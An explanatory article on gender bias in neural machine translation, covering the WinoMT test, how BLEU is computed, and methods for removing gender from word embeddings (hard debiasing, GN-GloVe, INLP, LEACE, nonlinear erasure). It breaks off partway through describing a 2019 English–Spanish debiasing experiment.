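# Debiased Word Embeddings in Machine Translation and Their Effect on BLEU Scores

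## How does gender bias appear in machine translation, and what do word embeddings have to do with it?

Current machine translation systems are neural networks that learn to translate from large collections of text. In that text, men appear more often than women, and some occupations appear mostly with men, others mostly with women. The systems reproduce these patterns. They tend to render doctors as men and nurses as women, sometimes even when the source text clearly indicates otherwise. Researchers call this tendency gender bias.

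One suspected source of gender bias in machine translation is word embeddings, the lists of numbers (vectors) that a neural network uses to represent words. Embeddings pick up gender stereotypes from text, and several groups have tried to make translations fairer by removing those stereotypes from the vectors. Judging whether they succeeded requires both a test of how the system handles gender and a measure of overall translation quality, usually a score called BLEU.

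### Stated gender and open gender

In the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation," "her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman. The English word "doctor" can mean a man or a woman, but a Spanish translator has to choose between "el doctor" and "la doctora". *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives "La doctora le pidio a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento" as a valid translation. It contrasts this with a machine translation that uses "el doctor" and "la enfermera", which changes the meaning by making the doctor a man.

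The English sentence does not specify the nurse's gender, however, so either "la enfermera" or "el enfermero" is acceptable. The sentence therefore contains two cases that need different treatment. A test can count errors where the source states a person's gender. Where it doesn't, any single choice is a guess, and only the pattern across many guesses can reveal a bias.

How gender bias appears depends partly on the pair of languages. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translations, follows a European Parliament report in distinguishing three types of language. Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Hungarian, have no gender in nouns or pronouns. Natural gender languages, such as English and Swedish, show it mainly in pronouns. Grammatical gender languages, such as the Romance and Slavic languages, show it in nouns, pronouns and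 the words that agree with them. Problems arise when a system translates into a language that marks gender more than the source does. For example, "I am a nurse" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation has to use either the feminine "un'infermiera" or the masculine "un infermiere".

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) made an early count of such guesses in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. In April 2018 they put 1,019 occupations into simple sentences ("he/she is an engineer") in 12 languages with gender-neutral pronouns, and used Google Translate to translate the sentences into English. Averaged over occupations and languages, 58.9% of the translations had a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one; they could not extract a pronoun from the rest. For jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the male share was 71.6% and the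 female share 4.2%. They compared the results with women's actual participation in these occupations, which they put at 41.3%, rather than with an even split.

One of their examples of a sentence that leaves gender open actually specifies it. Google Translate rendered the Hungarian "ő egy ápolónő" as "she's a nurse", which is correct because the ending "-nő" means "woman". Rescigno and colleagues explain this ending with "doktornő", the word for a female doctor. The mistake doesn't invalidate a count over 12 languages, but it shows how easy it is to confuse sentences that specify gender with those that don't.

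Researchers still measure gender bias against labor-market data. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) introduces a test set for translation from Basque in which masculine and feminine forms are both plausible, and compares the systems' choices with official employment statistics. When the source text doesn't specify gender, a system can instead let users choose between a masculine and a feminine translation, as Google Translate had begun to do in some cases by 2019.

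### WinoMT and gender accuracy

WinoMT is the standard test for stated gender. Stanovsky and colleagues built it by combining two sets of English sentences, Winogender (720 sentences) and WinoBias (3,168), which were designed to test whether software can work out which person a pronoun refers to. Like the doctor and nurse example, each sentence identifies people by their roles and includes a pronoun that refers to one of them. Human readers agree on which person it is about 95% of the time. Of the 3,888 sentences, 1,822 have a masculine pronoun, 1,826 a feminine one and 240 a neutral one (the paper's table has the first two totals swapped).

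WinoMT also sorts sentences by stereotype, using US Department of Labor statistics. The pronoun matches the occupation's stereotype in 1,584 pro-stereotypical sentences, as with a female housekeeper, and contradicts it in 1,584 anti-stereotypical ones, as with a male housekeeper or a female mechanic. The anti-stereotypical sentences are harder because a system cannot get the gender right by relying on the occupation alone.

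The scoring needs no human judge:

1. The system under test translates every sentence.
2. An alignment program, fast_align, matches the English words with their counterparts, for instance "the doctor" with "el doctor".
3. A grammar tool for the target language reads the gender from the article or the word ending.

Gender accuracy is the share of sentences in which the translation gives the person the gender that the source states. Stanovsky and colleagues checked the procedure against native speakers, who annotated 100 translations for each combination of system and language. The automatic results matched the human annotations 87% of the time on average, compared with 90% agreement among the humans. Some of the errors arise because the contracted article "l'" in French and Italian hides the gender, and because Hebrew spells the words for a male and a female baker identically. When the tool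 finds no gender, the procedure counts the translation as an error. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, found no detectable gender in 9.4% to 12.8% of the Italian translations of three models, so small differences in gender accuracy deserve some caution.

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems (Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN) on up to eight target languages. Gender accuracy ranged from 28.9% for SYSTRAN into Ukrainian to 74.1% for Microsoft into German. For Spanish, Google reached 53.1% and Amazon 59.4%. Two leading academic models did no better, with 49.4% into French and 52.5% into German. In every language, every system did better on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. The gap ranged from 5.3 to 47.3 points of F1, a score that combines how many cases a system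 finds with how many of its answers are right. Microsoft's German translations had the highest accuracy and scored equally well for men and women overall, but they still scored 30.2 points higher on stereotyped roles than on anti-stereotyped ones.

In a further experiment, the researchers added "pretty" before each noun for a female person and "handsome" before each noun for a male person, then reran Google Translate. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. The pronouns were unchanged, so the gender-stereotyped adjectives evidently affected the translation in cases where the pronouns had not.

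Newer systems make the same kind of error. Manna and colleagues tested three language models of about 7 billion parameters on translation from English into Italian. The best, TowerInstruct, which was tuned for translation, reached a gender accuracy of 58.6%, below the 60.9% of mBART, an older encoder-decoder system. On anti-stereotypical sentences about women, TowerInstruct's accuracy was 40.9%, and that of the general-purpose model Llama 2 was only 9.9%. They also used a stricter measure, which credits a model only if it gets both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence right. TowerInstruct did this for 36.7% of pairs, so a fair part of its ordinary accuracy came from sentences where its default gender happened to be correct.

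To see that default directly, the researchers replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they", which left the gender open, so no gender was right or wrong. Llama 2 used the masculine in 85.3% of translations with a detectable gender, and TowerInstruct did so in 75.2%.

These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the strongest models make this error. Stronger models do still make it, though. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) includes a ChatGPT translation, generated on July 26, 2026, of a sentence about a cook and a housekeeper. Changing the English pronoun did not change the stereotyped gender in the Italian. This single example does not show how often the error occurs.

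### BLEU

WinoMT measures only gender and comes without human translations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) relied on hired professional translators to produce them for 100 WinoMT sentences. BLEU needs human translations as references, so researchers compute it on other texts, often news articles. A typical debiasing study therefore reports gender results on one set of sentences and translation quality on another.

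Researchers at IBM devised BLEU in 2001. It compares a system's output with one or more human reference translations by counting the word sequences they share. For each sequence length n from one to four words, the precision p(n) is the fraction of sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. A sequence is counted as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a limit known as clipping. For example, the output "the the the the the the the" scores 2 out of 7 on single words against "the cat is on the mat", but would score 7 out of 7 without clipping.

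BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP. On the usual scale from 0 to 100:

BLEU = 100 × BP × [p(1) × p(2) × p(3) × p(4)]^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. The penalty lowers the score when a system achieves high precision by outputting only a few high-confidence words.

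Suppose the output is "the cat is on a mat" and the reference is "the cat is on the mat". Five of six single words match, as do three of five two-word sequences, two of four three-word sequences and one of three four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/12, and its fourth root is about 0.537. The sentences are equally long, so the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 and BLEU is 53.7. The one wrong word lowers the score by 46 points because it also breaks every longer sequence that contains it. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set of perhaps thousands of sentences, where a single word hardly changes the score. Gender affects the score only through articles, endings and pronouns, and BLEU gives words that carry gender no more weight than any others.

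### Where a translation model keeps its word vectors

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, typically with a few hundred dimensions. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up close together, and the differences between vectors carry meaning. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a widely used 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". The same arithmetic also produces the analogy "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse".

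The gender direction is the line along which "she" and "he" differ, and every word has a position on it. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest toward "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest toward "he". The embedding puts "nurse" nearer to "female" than to "male", even though, as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse" because writers mention what is unusual. A word's position depends on all the words that appear around it, not only on direct pairings like these.

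A translation model may start from ready-made vectors like these or learn its own. Most models of the period have an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which generates the translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known design, the Transformer. For the sentence about the doctor, translation works roughly as follows.

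The encoder looks up a vector for each English word in a table. The vector for "doctor" is the same in every sentence, so it contains nothing about "her". The layers above the table then mix the vectors through a mechanism called attention, which can carry information from the pronoun to the noun. The decoder writes the Spanish one piece at a time. At each step it uses another table to look up the vector of the piece it just wrote, and combines this with the encoder's results into a single vector, the decoder state. It then compares the state with every row of an output table to score all possible next pieces.

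Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, give the formula for that last step: the probability of a word is proportional to e raised to the product of its output vector and the decoder state. For the first word of the Spanish sentence, it follows that

P("El") / P("La") = e^[(v("El") − v("La")) · g]

where v is a row of the output table, g the decoder state and the dot an inner product. The article comes before the noun, so the model has largely committed itself to a gender before it writes "doctor" or "doctora". If g reflects the masculine leaning of "doctor" more strongly than the pronoun "her", the translation begins with "El". This is the basic reason for suspecting the embeddings. It is also a reason for doubt, because g depends on all the layers in between.

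A model of this kind thus has three tables of word vectors, one each for the encoder input, the decoder input and the decoder output. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) treats each table as a separate place to apply debiasing, but the tables can also be merged. Press and Wolf combined all three into one, which cut an English–French model from 168 million parameters to 80 million and left BLEU about the same (33.46 against 33.13). Vaswani and colleagues also share one table. In such a model, any change to a word's vector affects all three places.

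A row in these tables often represents only part of a word. Early neural systems had vocabularies of only about 30,000 to 50,000 words, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, got around this limit by splitting rare words into pieces, or subword tokens. Their method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair. After training on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". Common words stay whole. Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, found that feminine forms of occupations, such as the Spanish "doctora", tend to be split into more pieces than masculine ones. The splitting itself does not seem to reduce accuracy, since the number of pieces no longer had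 a significant effect once they accounted for how often each form occurs in the training text. But if a debiasing method edits the vectors of whole words, there is no single row to edit for a word that the model stores in pieces.

Intrinsic bias is bias in the word vectors themselves, such as the position of "nurse" on the gender direction. Extrinsic bias is bias in the system's output, such as "el doctor" for a woman, and is the only kind a reader of the Spanish translation sees. Hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016, removes the gender direction from the vectors of gender-neutral words, so it acts only on intrinsic bias. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* notes from earlier work that the two kinds of bias are not necessarily correlated.

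## How is gender bias removed from word embeddings?

Hard debiasing, INLP and LEACE edit word vectors after training, while GN-GloVe changes the training itself. Each method relies on a definition of how word vectors encode gender, and much of the disagreement about whether debiasing works is about that definition.

### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues first divide the vocabulary into gender-specific and gender-neutral words. Gender-specific words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", have a gender by definition and keep it. All other words, including "nurse", count as gender-neutral. Using dictionary definitions, the researchers picked out 218 gender-specific words from a vocabulary of 26,377, then trained a classifier to extend the list to the full embedding of 3 million entries, which gave 6,449 gender-specific words. The classifier makes a fair number of mistakes (its F1 was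 about 63 out of 100), so the method edits some words it should leave alone and misses some it should edit.

All vectors have length 1. The method then has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction. The researchers take ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtract one vector in each pair from the other. Principal component analysis, which finds the lines along which a set of vectors varies most, gives a single direction g that accounts for most of the variation in the ten differences. Using several pairs helps because individual words are noisy. "Man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation.
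2. Neutralize. For every gender-neutral word w, subtract the part that lies along g and rescale the rest to length 1:

   w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

3. Equalize. Give the two words of a pair such as "she" and "he" the same values outside the gender direction and opposite values on it. If ν is the average of the two vectors without its gender part, the new vectors are

   w′ = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

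Suppose word vectors have three coordinates and the first is the gender direction, with negative values on the feminine side. Let "nurse" be (−0.36, 0.48, 0.80). Removing the gender part leaves (0, 0.48, 0.80), which has length 0.93, and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 0.51, 0.86).

Now let "she" be (−0.80, 0.60, 0) and "he" be (0.60, 0, 0.80). The similarity of two words is the inner product of their vectors. "Nurse" starts out closer to "she" (0.58) than to "he" (0.42). Neutralizing alone would make it closer to "he" (0.69) than to "she" (0.31), because the two pronouns also differ outside the gender direction. Equalizing changes the pronouns to (−0.87, 0.30, 0.40) and (0.87, 0.30, 0.40), and the neutralized "nurse" then has a similarity of 0.50 to both.

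Equalizing also deletes differences unrelated to stereotypes. For example, in English one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore tried a softer version that balances removing gender against preserving the original similarities, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

In a test of hard debiasing, the embedding generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he", and crowd workers rated them. The share that most workers judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6% after debiasing. The embedding also completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. One similarity score went from 62.3 to 62.4, another went from 54.5 to 54.1, and the analogy score stayed at 57.0.

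They were less sure about indirect bias, their term for a gender association between two words that are both supposed to be neutral. "Receptionist", for instance, was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that the gender direction accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the line between "softball" and "football", though "bookkeeper" still was. They did not measure indirect bias across the vocabulary because they had no ground truth for how much of such a similarity is legitimate.

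### GN-GloVe

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) criticized hard debiasing because it depends on a separate classifier to find the neutral words and removes gender information that some applications, such as medical ones, need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, confines gender information to reserved dimensions of each word vector during training.

It builds on GloVe, a method that learns vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. The GloVe loss is

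J_G = Σ f(X_ij) (w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)²

where X_ij is the number of times word j occurs near word i, w_i is the vector of word i, w̃_j is the vector of j as a context word, the b terms are adjustable constants, and f limits the influence of very frequent pairs. Training makes the inner product of two vectors match the logarithm of their count as closely as possible.

GN-GloVe splits each vector into two parts, w = [w(a); w(g)]. The part w(g) is a single coordinate reserved for gender, and w(a) is everything else. The full loss is

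J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_D = −|Σ_male w(g) − Σ_female w(g)|

J_E = Σ_neutral (v_g · w(a))²

The sums in J_D run over words that are male or female by definition. Minimizing J_D pushes the two groups apart on the reserved last coordinate, and restricting every coordinate to between −1 and 1 limits how far apart they can get. J_E penalizes any gender information in the rest of a neutral word's vector. The direction v_g is the average difference between the w(a) parts of the words in a list of male-female pairs, and the program recomputes it at the start of each pass through the data. After training, a user who wants vectors without gender can drop the last coordinate.

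GN-GloVe removes less gender from occupation words than hard debiasing, by the measure Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced. The average size of these words' projection on the "he"–"she" direction was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe better preserves gender that is part of a word's meaning. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 440 questions, each requiring a choice of which of four word pairs was most like "he" and "she". GN-GloVe chose a pair such as "waiter" and "waitress" in 97.7% of them, compared with 84.1% for GloVe after hard debiasing and 80.2% for ordinary GloVe.

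Researchers also tested the vectors in a program that decides which noun a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the program scored 30.2 F1 points higher on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. Hard debiasing cut this gap to 15.7 points and GN-GloVe to 20.5, or 16.1 without the gender coordinate. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.6 points at most. Changing the vectors can therefore reduce bias in a system's output, at least on this task, although at least half the gap remained.

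The gender coordinate also contains stereotypes. "Doctor" and "housekeeper" lean in opposite directions on it, just as "waiter" and "waitress" do, because the method separates gender from other information without distinguishing words that are gendered by definition from those that are gendered by stereotype.

### Stereotyped words still cluster

Both methods treat bias as a word's position on the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this position is only an indicator of bias, though a good one, and that removing it mostly hides the problem. After debiasing, "nurse" may be no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

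Hard debiasing barely changes the similarity between two typical occupation words. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that occupation words had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. For two words with that value, the gender direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity, on a scale where identical words score 1. Removing it affects the most strongly gendered words more, but their other coordinates still reflect the words that appear near them in text.

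Gonen and Goldberg ran a series of tests on the published vectors, leaving out words that the earlier studies listed as gendered by definition. They labeled the remaining words male- or female-biased by their position in the original embedding, then checked how much of that labeling they could recover after debiasing:

| Test | Hard debiasing, before → after | GN-GloVe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
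| Agreement between two automatic clusters and gender, 1,000 most biased words | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Correlation between original bias and share of male-biased neighbors, whole vocabulary | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that predicts a word's original bias | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

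For GN-GloVe, "before" means ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. The clustering program received no gender labels, and chance agreement would be 50%. The classifier was trained on 1,000 words and had to predict the bias of 4,000 others, so it must have learned a general pattern.

They also repeated three association tests from earlier research, which compare how close men's and women's names lie to sets of topic words. After debiasing with either method, the names still differed significantly in their closeness to career versus family words, mathematics versus arts words, and science versus arts words. The science result for hard debiasing was borderline (p = 0.047).

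The results are strong evidence that a network could relearn stereotypes from debiased vectors. If receptionists are often women in its training data, the network can extend that pattern to "nurse" because the two words' vectors are close together. The results are weaker evidence about how much of the remaining structure is objectionable. The most female-biased words in the clustering test included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp". A good embedding should group words about infant care together and words about sport together, whatever their association with gender, so a debiasing method that broke up every such cluster would remove information about what the words mean.

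### INLP

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded with a method that learns which directions to remove. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, works as follows:

1. Label a set of words by gender association.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, so all it uses is the vector's position along its weight vector u.
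3. Remove that direction from every vector. If u has length 1, the new vector is

   x′ = x − (u · x)u

4. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Step 3 makes the first classifier useless because it sets every word's position along u to zero. Another classifier can still succeed, because several directions may each carry part of the same information.

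Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe vectors, using 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words, and removed 35 directions. They labelled each word by its position on the "he"–"she" direction, the same measure Bolukbasi and colleagues used, but INLP also removes other directions that predict those labels. A linear classifier could still identify a word's gender association 80.7% of the time after they removed ten directions derived from hand-picked word pairs, compared with 54.4% after they removed ten INLP directions.

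They then reran the tests of Gonen and Goldberg with all 35 directions removed, and the results were mixed:

- Linear classification fell from 100% to 49.3%.
- The clusters no longer matched gender. A measure of overlap between the two fell from 100% to 0.31%.
- None of the three association tests with names was significant any longer (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761).
- The correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbors fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.
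- A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

INLP breaks up the clusters, which neither earlier method did, but much of the bias among neighbors remains. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that some of what remains is hard to call bias. "Chemist", for example, may still count as male-biased by this test only because it lies near other science words that were originally male-biased.

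INLP also changed the vectors in ways not obviously related to gender. Their correlation with human judgments on SimLex-999, a word similarity test, rose from 0.373 to 0.489. A gain this large on a test that doesn't measure gender suggests that removing directions can improve an embedding for other reasons, so better quality after debiasing doesn't by itself show that gender bias had been hurting quality.

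It's also doubtful that INLP needs to remove so many directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared INLP's 35 projections with a single projection along the line between the average male-biased word and the average female-biased word. The single projection was about as good at preventing linear classifiers from detecting gender, and it changed the neighbors of randomly chosen words less. INLP still did better on the association tests with names.

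### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. For gender, this means the average vector of the male-biased words must equal that of the female-biased words, and removing one direction can be enough to make them equal.

One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. If both groups have the same average vector, the predictor gives both the same average output. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at that average output. The predictor therefore cannot beat one that ignores the vector.

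Many maps make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated. P picks out the part of the rescaled vector that correlates with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector. It needs no rounds of training because all the terms come directly from averages and covariances.

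With two gender groups the formula becomes simpler. If d is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors (assumed invertible), then

r(x) = x − d [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

In a simple example, the vectors have two coordinates and an overall average of zero. The groups' averages differ only on the first coordinate, each coordinate has variance 2, and the covariance between them is 1. The formula then turns any vector (a, b) into (b/2, b). An ordinary projection would set the first coordinate to zero, turning (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE gives (1, 2), a smaller change, because it replaces the first coordinate with the best linear guess from the second. The groups have the same average on the second coordinate, so this guess doesn't reintroduce the difference between them.

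The guarantee is stronger than INLP's, which depends on when the classifiers stop succeeding, but it covers only linear predictors and the words and labels used to fit the map. It also applies only to the data as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this with protection within each category that a task distinguishes. For example, female and male nurses might differ in one direction and female and male surgeons in the opposite direction. The overall female and male averages could then be equal while gender remained easy to predict within each profession.

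In their main tests of LEACE, Belrose and colleagues used the language model BERT to turn short biographies into vectors, and a classifier to predict each person's profession from the vectors. LEACE reduced linear prediction of gender to chance. The classifier's accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference between men and women in how often it recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. These tests did not repeat the clustering experiments.

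When they retrained the profession classifier on the altered vectors, however, the difference went back up to 0.158. LEACE doesn't provide protection within professions, which may explain part of the rebound. The rebound matters for translation because a model trained on debiased embeddings could adapt in the same way.

### What nonlinear classifiers can still recover

Two groups of words can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose that female-biased words lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and male-biased words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing and logistic regression could do no better than guess. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every female-biased word and −1 for every male-biased one. A neural network can learn such a rule, so gender can remain detectable even after a successful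 linear erasure.

After INLP, a small network could still predict gender with 85% accuracy, so real embeddings do contain such patterns. But the result depends on the type of classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a different nonlinear classifier, the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors. A classifier's failure to predict gender therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone.

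Newer methods try to remove the nonlinear traces too. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors, not just its average, the same for each gender. Their measure of the difference between two distributions is zero only when the two are identical. Users can choose how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more gender information but also more of the other information in the vectors.

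Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier nonlinear methods, even those that retrain the language model, left gender partly recoverable. In the biographies, the vectors of men and women in the same profession could still be told apart. Their method, Obliviator, reduces the statistical dependence between vector and gender in many small steps.

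Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reported a better trade-off. They train one network to compress a vector x into an erased version z, and a second network to rebuild x from z together with the gender label. The loss is

L = (reconstruction error) + λ × (dependence between z and gender)

The second network receives gender separately, so z needs to contain everything except gender. On BERT vectors of biographies, gender accuracy fell to about 56%, roughly chance for these data, while profession accuracy stayed at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was about 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels.

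Simai and colleagues also prove that z contains no gender information and loses nothing else under three conditions: reconstruction is perfect, z is fully independent of gender, and the rest of the information in x was already independent of gender. Training only approximates the first two conditions, and the third is an assumption about the data. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that it is infeasible to erase a concept so that no nonlinear classifier can detect it, without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. The 2026 result from Simai and colleagues doesn't refute this conjecture, since it holds only under those ideal conditions.

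Most of this evidence comes from vectors that represent whole biographies, and none comes from the word embeddings of a translation model. It is still relevant to translation because the layers after the encoder's input embeddings are nonlinear, and linear erasure at the input does not guarantee that those layers cannot recover gender information.

### Why grammatical gender makes removal harder

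Researchers first developed these methods for English, and Bolukbasi and colleagues left open the question of languages with grammatical gender. Zhao and colleagues wrote that GN-GloVe could work in any language with a list of words that are gendered by definition. However, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, considered it unclear whether either hard debiasing or GN-GloVe extends to languages with grammatical gender.

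Grammatical agreement is one difficulty in removing gender bias. "The tired doctor" is "el doctor cansado" in Spanish if the doctor is a man and "la doctora cansada" if she is a woman. The article, noun and adjective all change, so the decoder needs vectors that distinguish masculine from feminine forms.

The formula for the decoder's choice between two words shows what happens if they no longer do. Suppose that the output vector of "El" is (0.6, 0.8) and that of "La" is (−0.6, 0.8), so that they differ only in gender. If the source sentence is about a woman, the decoder state might have −2 as its first coordinate. Then

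P("El") / P("La") = e^(1.2 × (−2)) ≈ 0.09

and "La" is about 11 times as likely as "El". If a debiasing method sets the first coordinate of both words to zero, their vectors become identical and the ratio is 1 for every possible decoder state. The model can no longer use gender to choose the article, even when the source states it clearly.

In this example, the −2 could come from the pronoun "her" or from the stereotype attached to "nurse". The output vectors are the same in both cases, so erasing gender from them blocks factual gender and ordinary gender agreement as well as the stereotype.

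Fitting LEACE to all the masculine and feminine forms in the output table would have a similar effect on a larger scale, because it would give both groups the same average vector. For any decoder state, the average score of the feminine forms would equal that of the masculine forms, apart from any constants the model adds to each word's score. The decoder could still favor particular feminine words, but it couldn't favor feminine forms over masculine ones on average.

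Hard debiasing avoids this problem by editing only gender-neutral words, but "doctora" is feminine by definition, so the method would not change it or most other Spanish words for occupations. The stereotype lies in how readily the model chooses "doctor" over "doctora", and there may be no neutral word to correct. Spanish nouns for things also have gender. "Mesa" (table) is feminine and "libro" (book) is masculine, so a gender direction estimated from Spanish words could easily mix grammatical gender with associations about people.

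GN-GloVe looks more suitable in principle because it keeps gender in a coordinate that a decoder could use for agreement. But that coordinate also contains stereotypes, such as those for "doctor" and "housekeeper" in English, so dropping it to remove them also removes the gender information needed for agreement.

Erasing information that a system needs can harm its performance. In an experiment outside translation, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the input to every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The result shows that language models rely heavily on grammatical information that a linear method can remove. Debiasing one embedding table should do less damage, because gender is a narrower property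 than part of speech and the experiment erased part of speech throughout the network.

Simai and colleagues studied the trade-off with artificial data. They made one of three hidden quantities depend on the property to be erased, and varied the strength of the dependence. Their method left the property predictable only at chance level, however strong the dependence. The two unrelated quantities remained almost fully recoverable, but the related one became harder to recover as the dependence grew. Grammatical gender is close to the extreme case of this dependence, because the gender an adjective needs for agreement is largely the information the method is meant to erase.

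Debiasing is safer on the English side of a translation model because English articles and adjectives don't agree in gender. The encoder can lose the feminine association of "nurse" without losing any grammatical information, but it still has to represent "her" as feminine. Hard debiasing keeps pronouns distinct by design, but INLP and LEACE produce maps that apply to any vector, including those of pronouns, so the user has to choose which words to alter. In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, debiasing every token in the vocabulary produced garbled translations.

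## What did the 2019 English–Spanish experiment find?

In their 2019 workshop paper, *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe in a working translation system. They described the study as the first to propose debiasing techniques for machine translation. According to the abstract, translation quality rose by up to one BLEU point, and the system learned to "equalize existing biases".

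Both results are in the paper's tables, but they come from different systems. Most of the BLEU gain also appears in a system with ordinary embeddings, which still contain all their gender information.

### Ten systems with different starting vectors

The study compares ten Transformers, all with the standard settings of the OpenNMT translation toolkit. All ten were trained on the same 16,554,790 pairs of English and Spanish sentences, with about 428 million English words and 477 million Spanish ones. The text came from United Nations documents, the European Parliament, web pages and news. Training took about three or five days per system, depending on the graphics processors.

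A translation model's word vectors normally start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. The baseline system worked this way. For the other nine, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà first trained word vectors with 512 dimensions on the same text, then used them as starting values. They compared three kinds:

- ordinary GloVe vectors
- the same GloVe vectors after hard debiasing
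- GN-GloVe vectors

The researchers put each kind of embedding in the encoder, the decoder or both, for nine combinations. Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe both need lists of gendered words. The researchers translated the English lists into Spanish by hand and changed pairs that didn't carry over.

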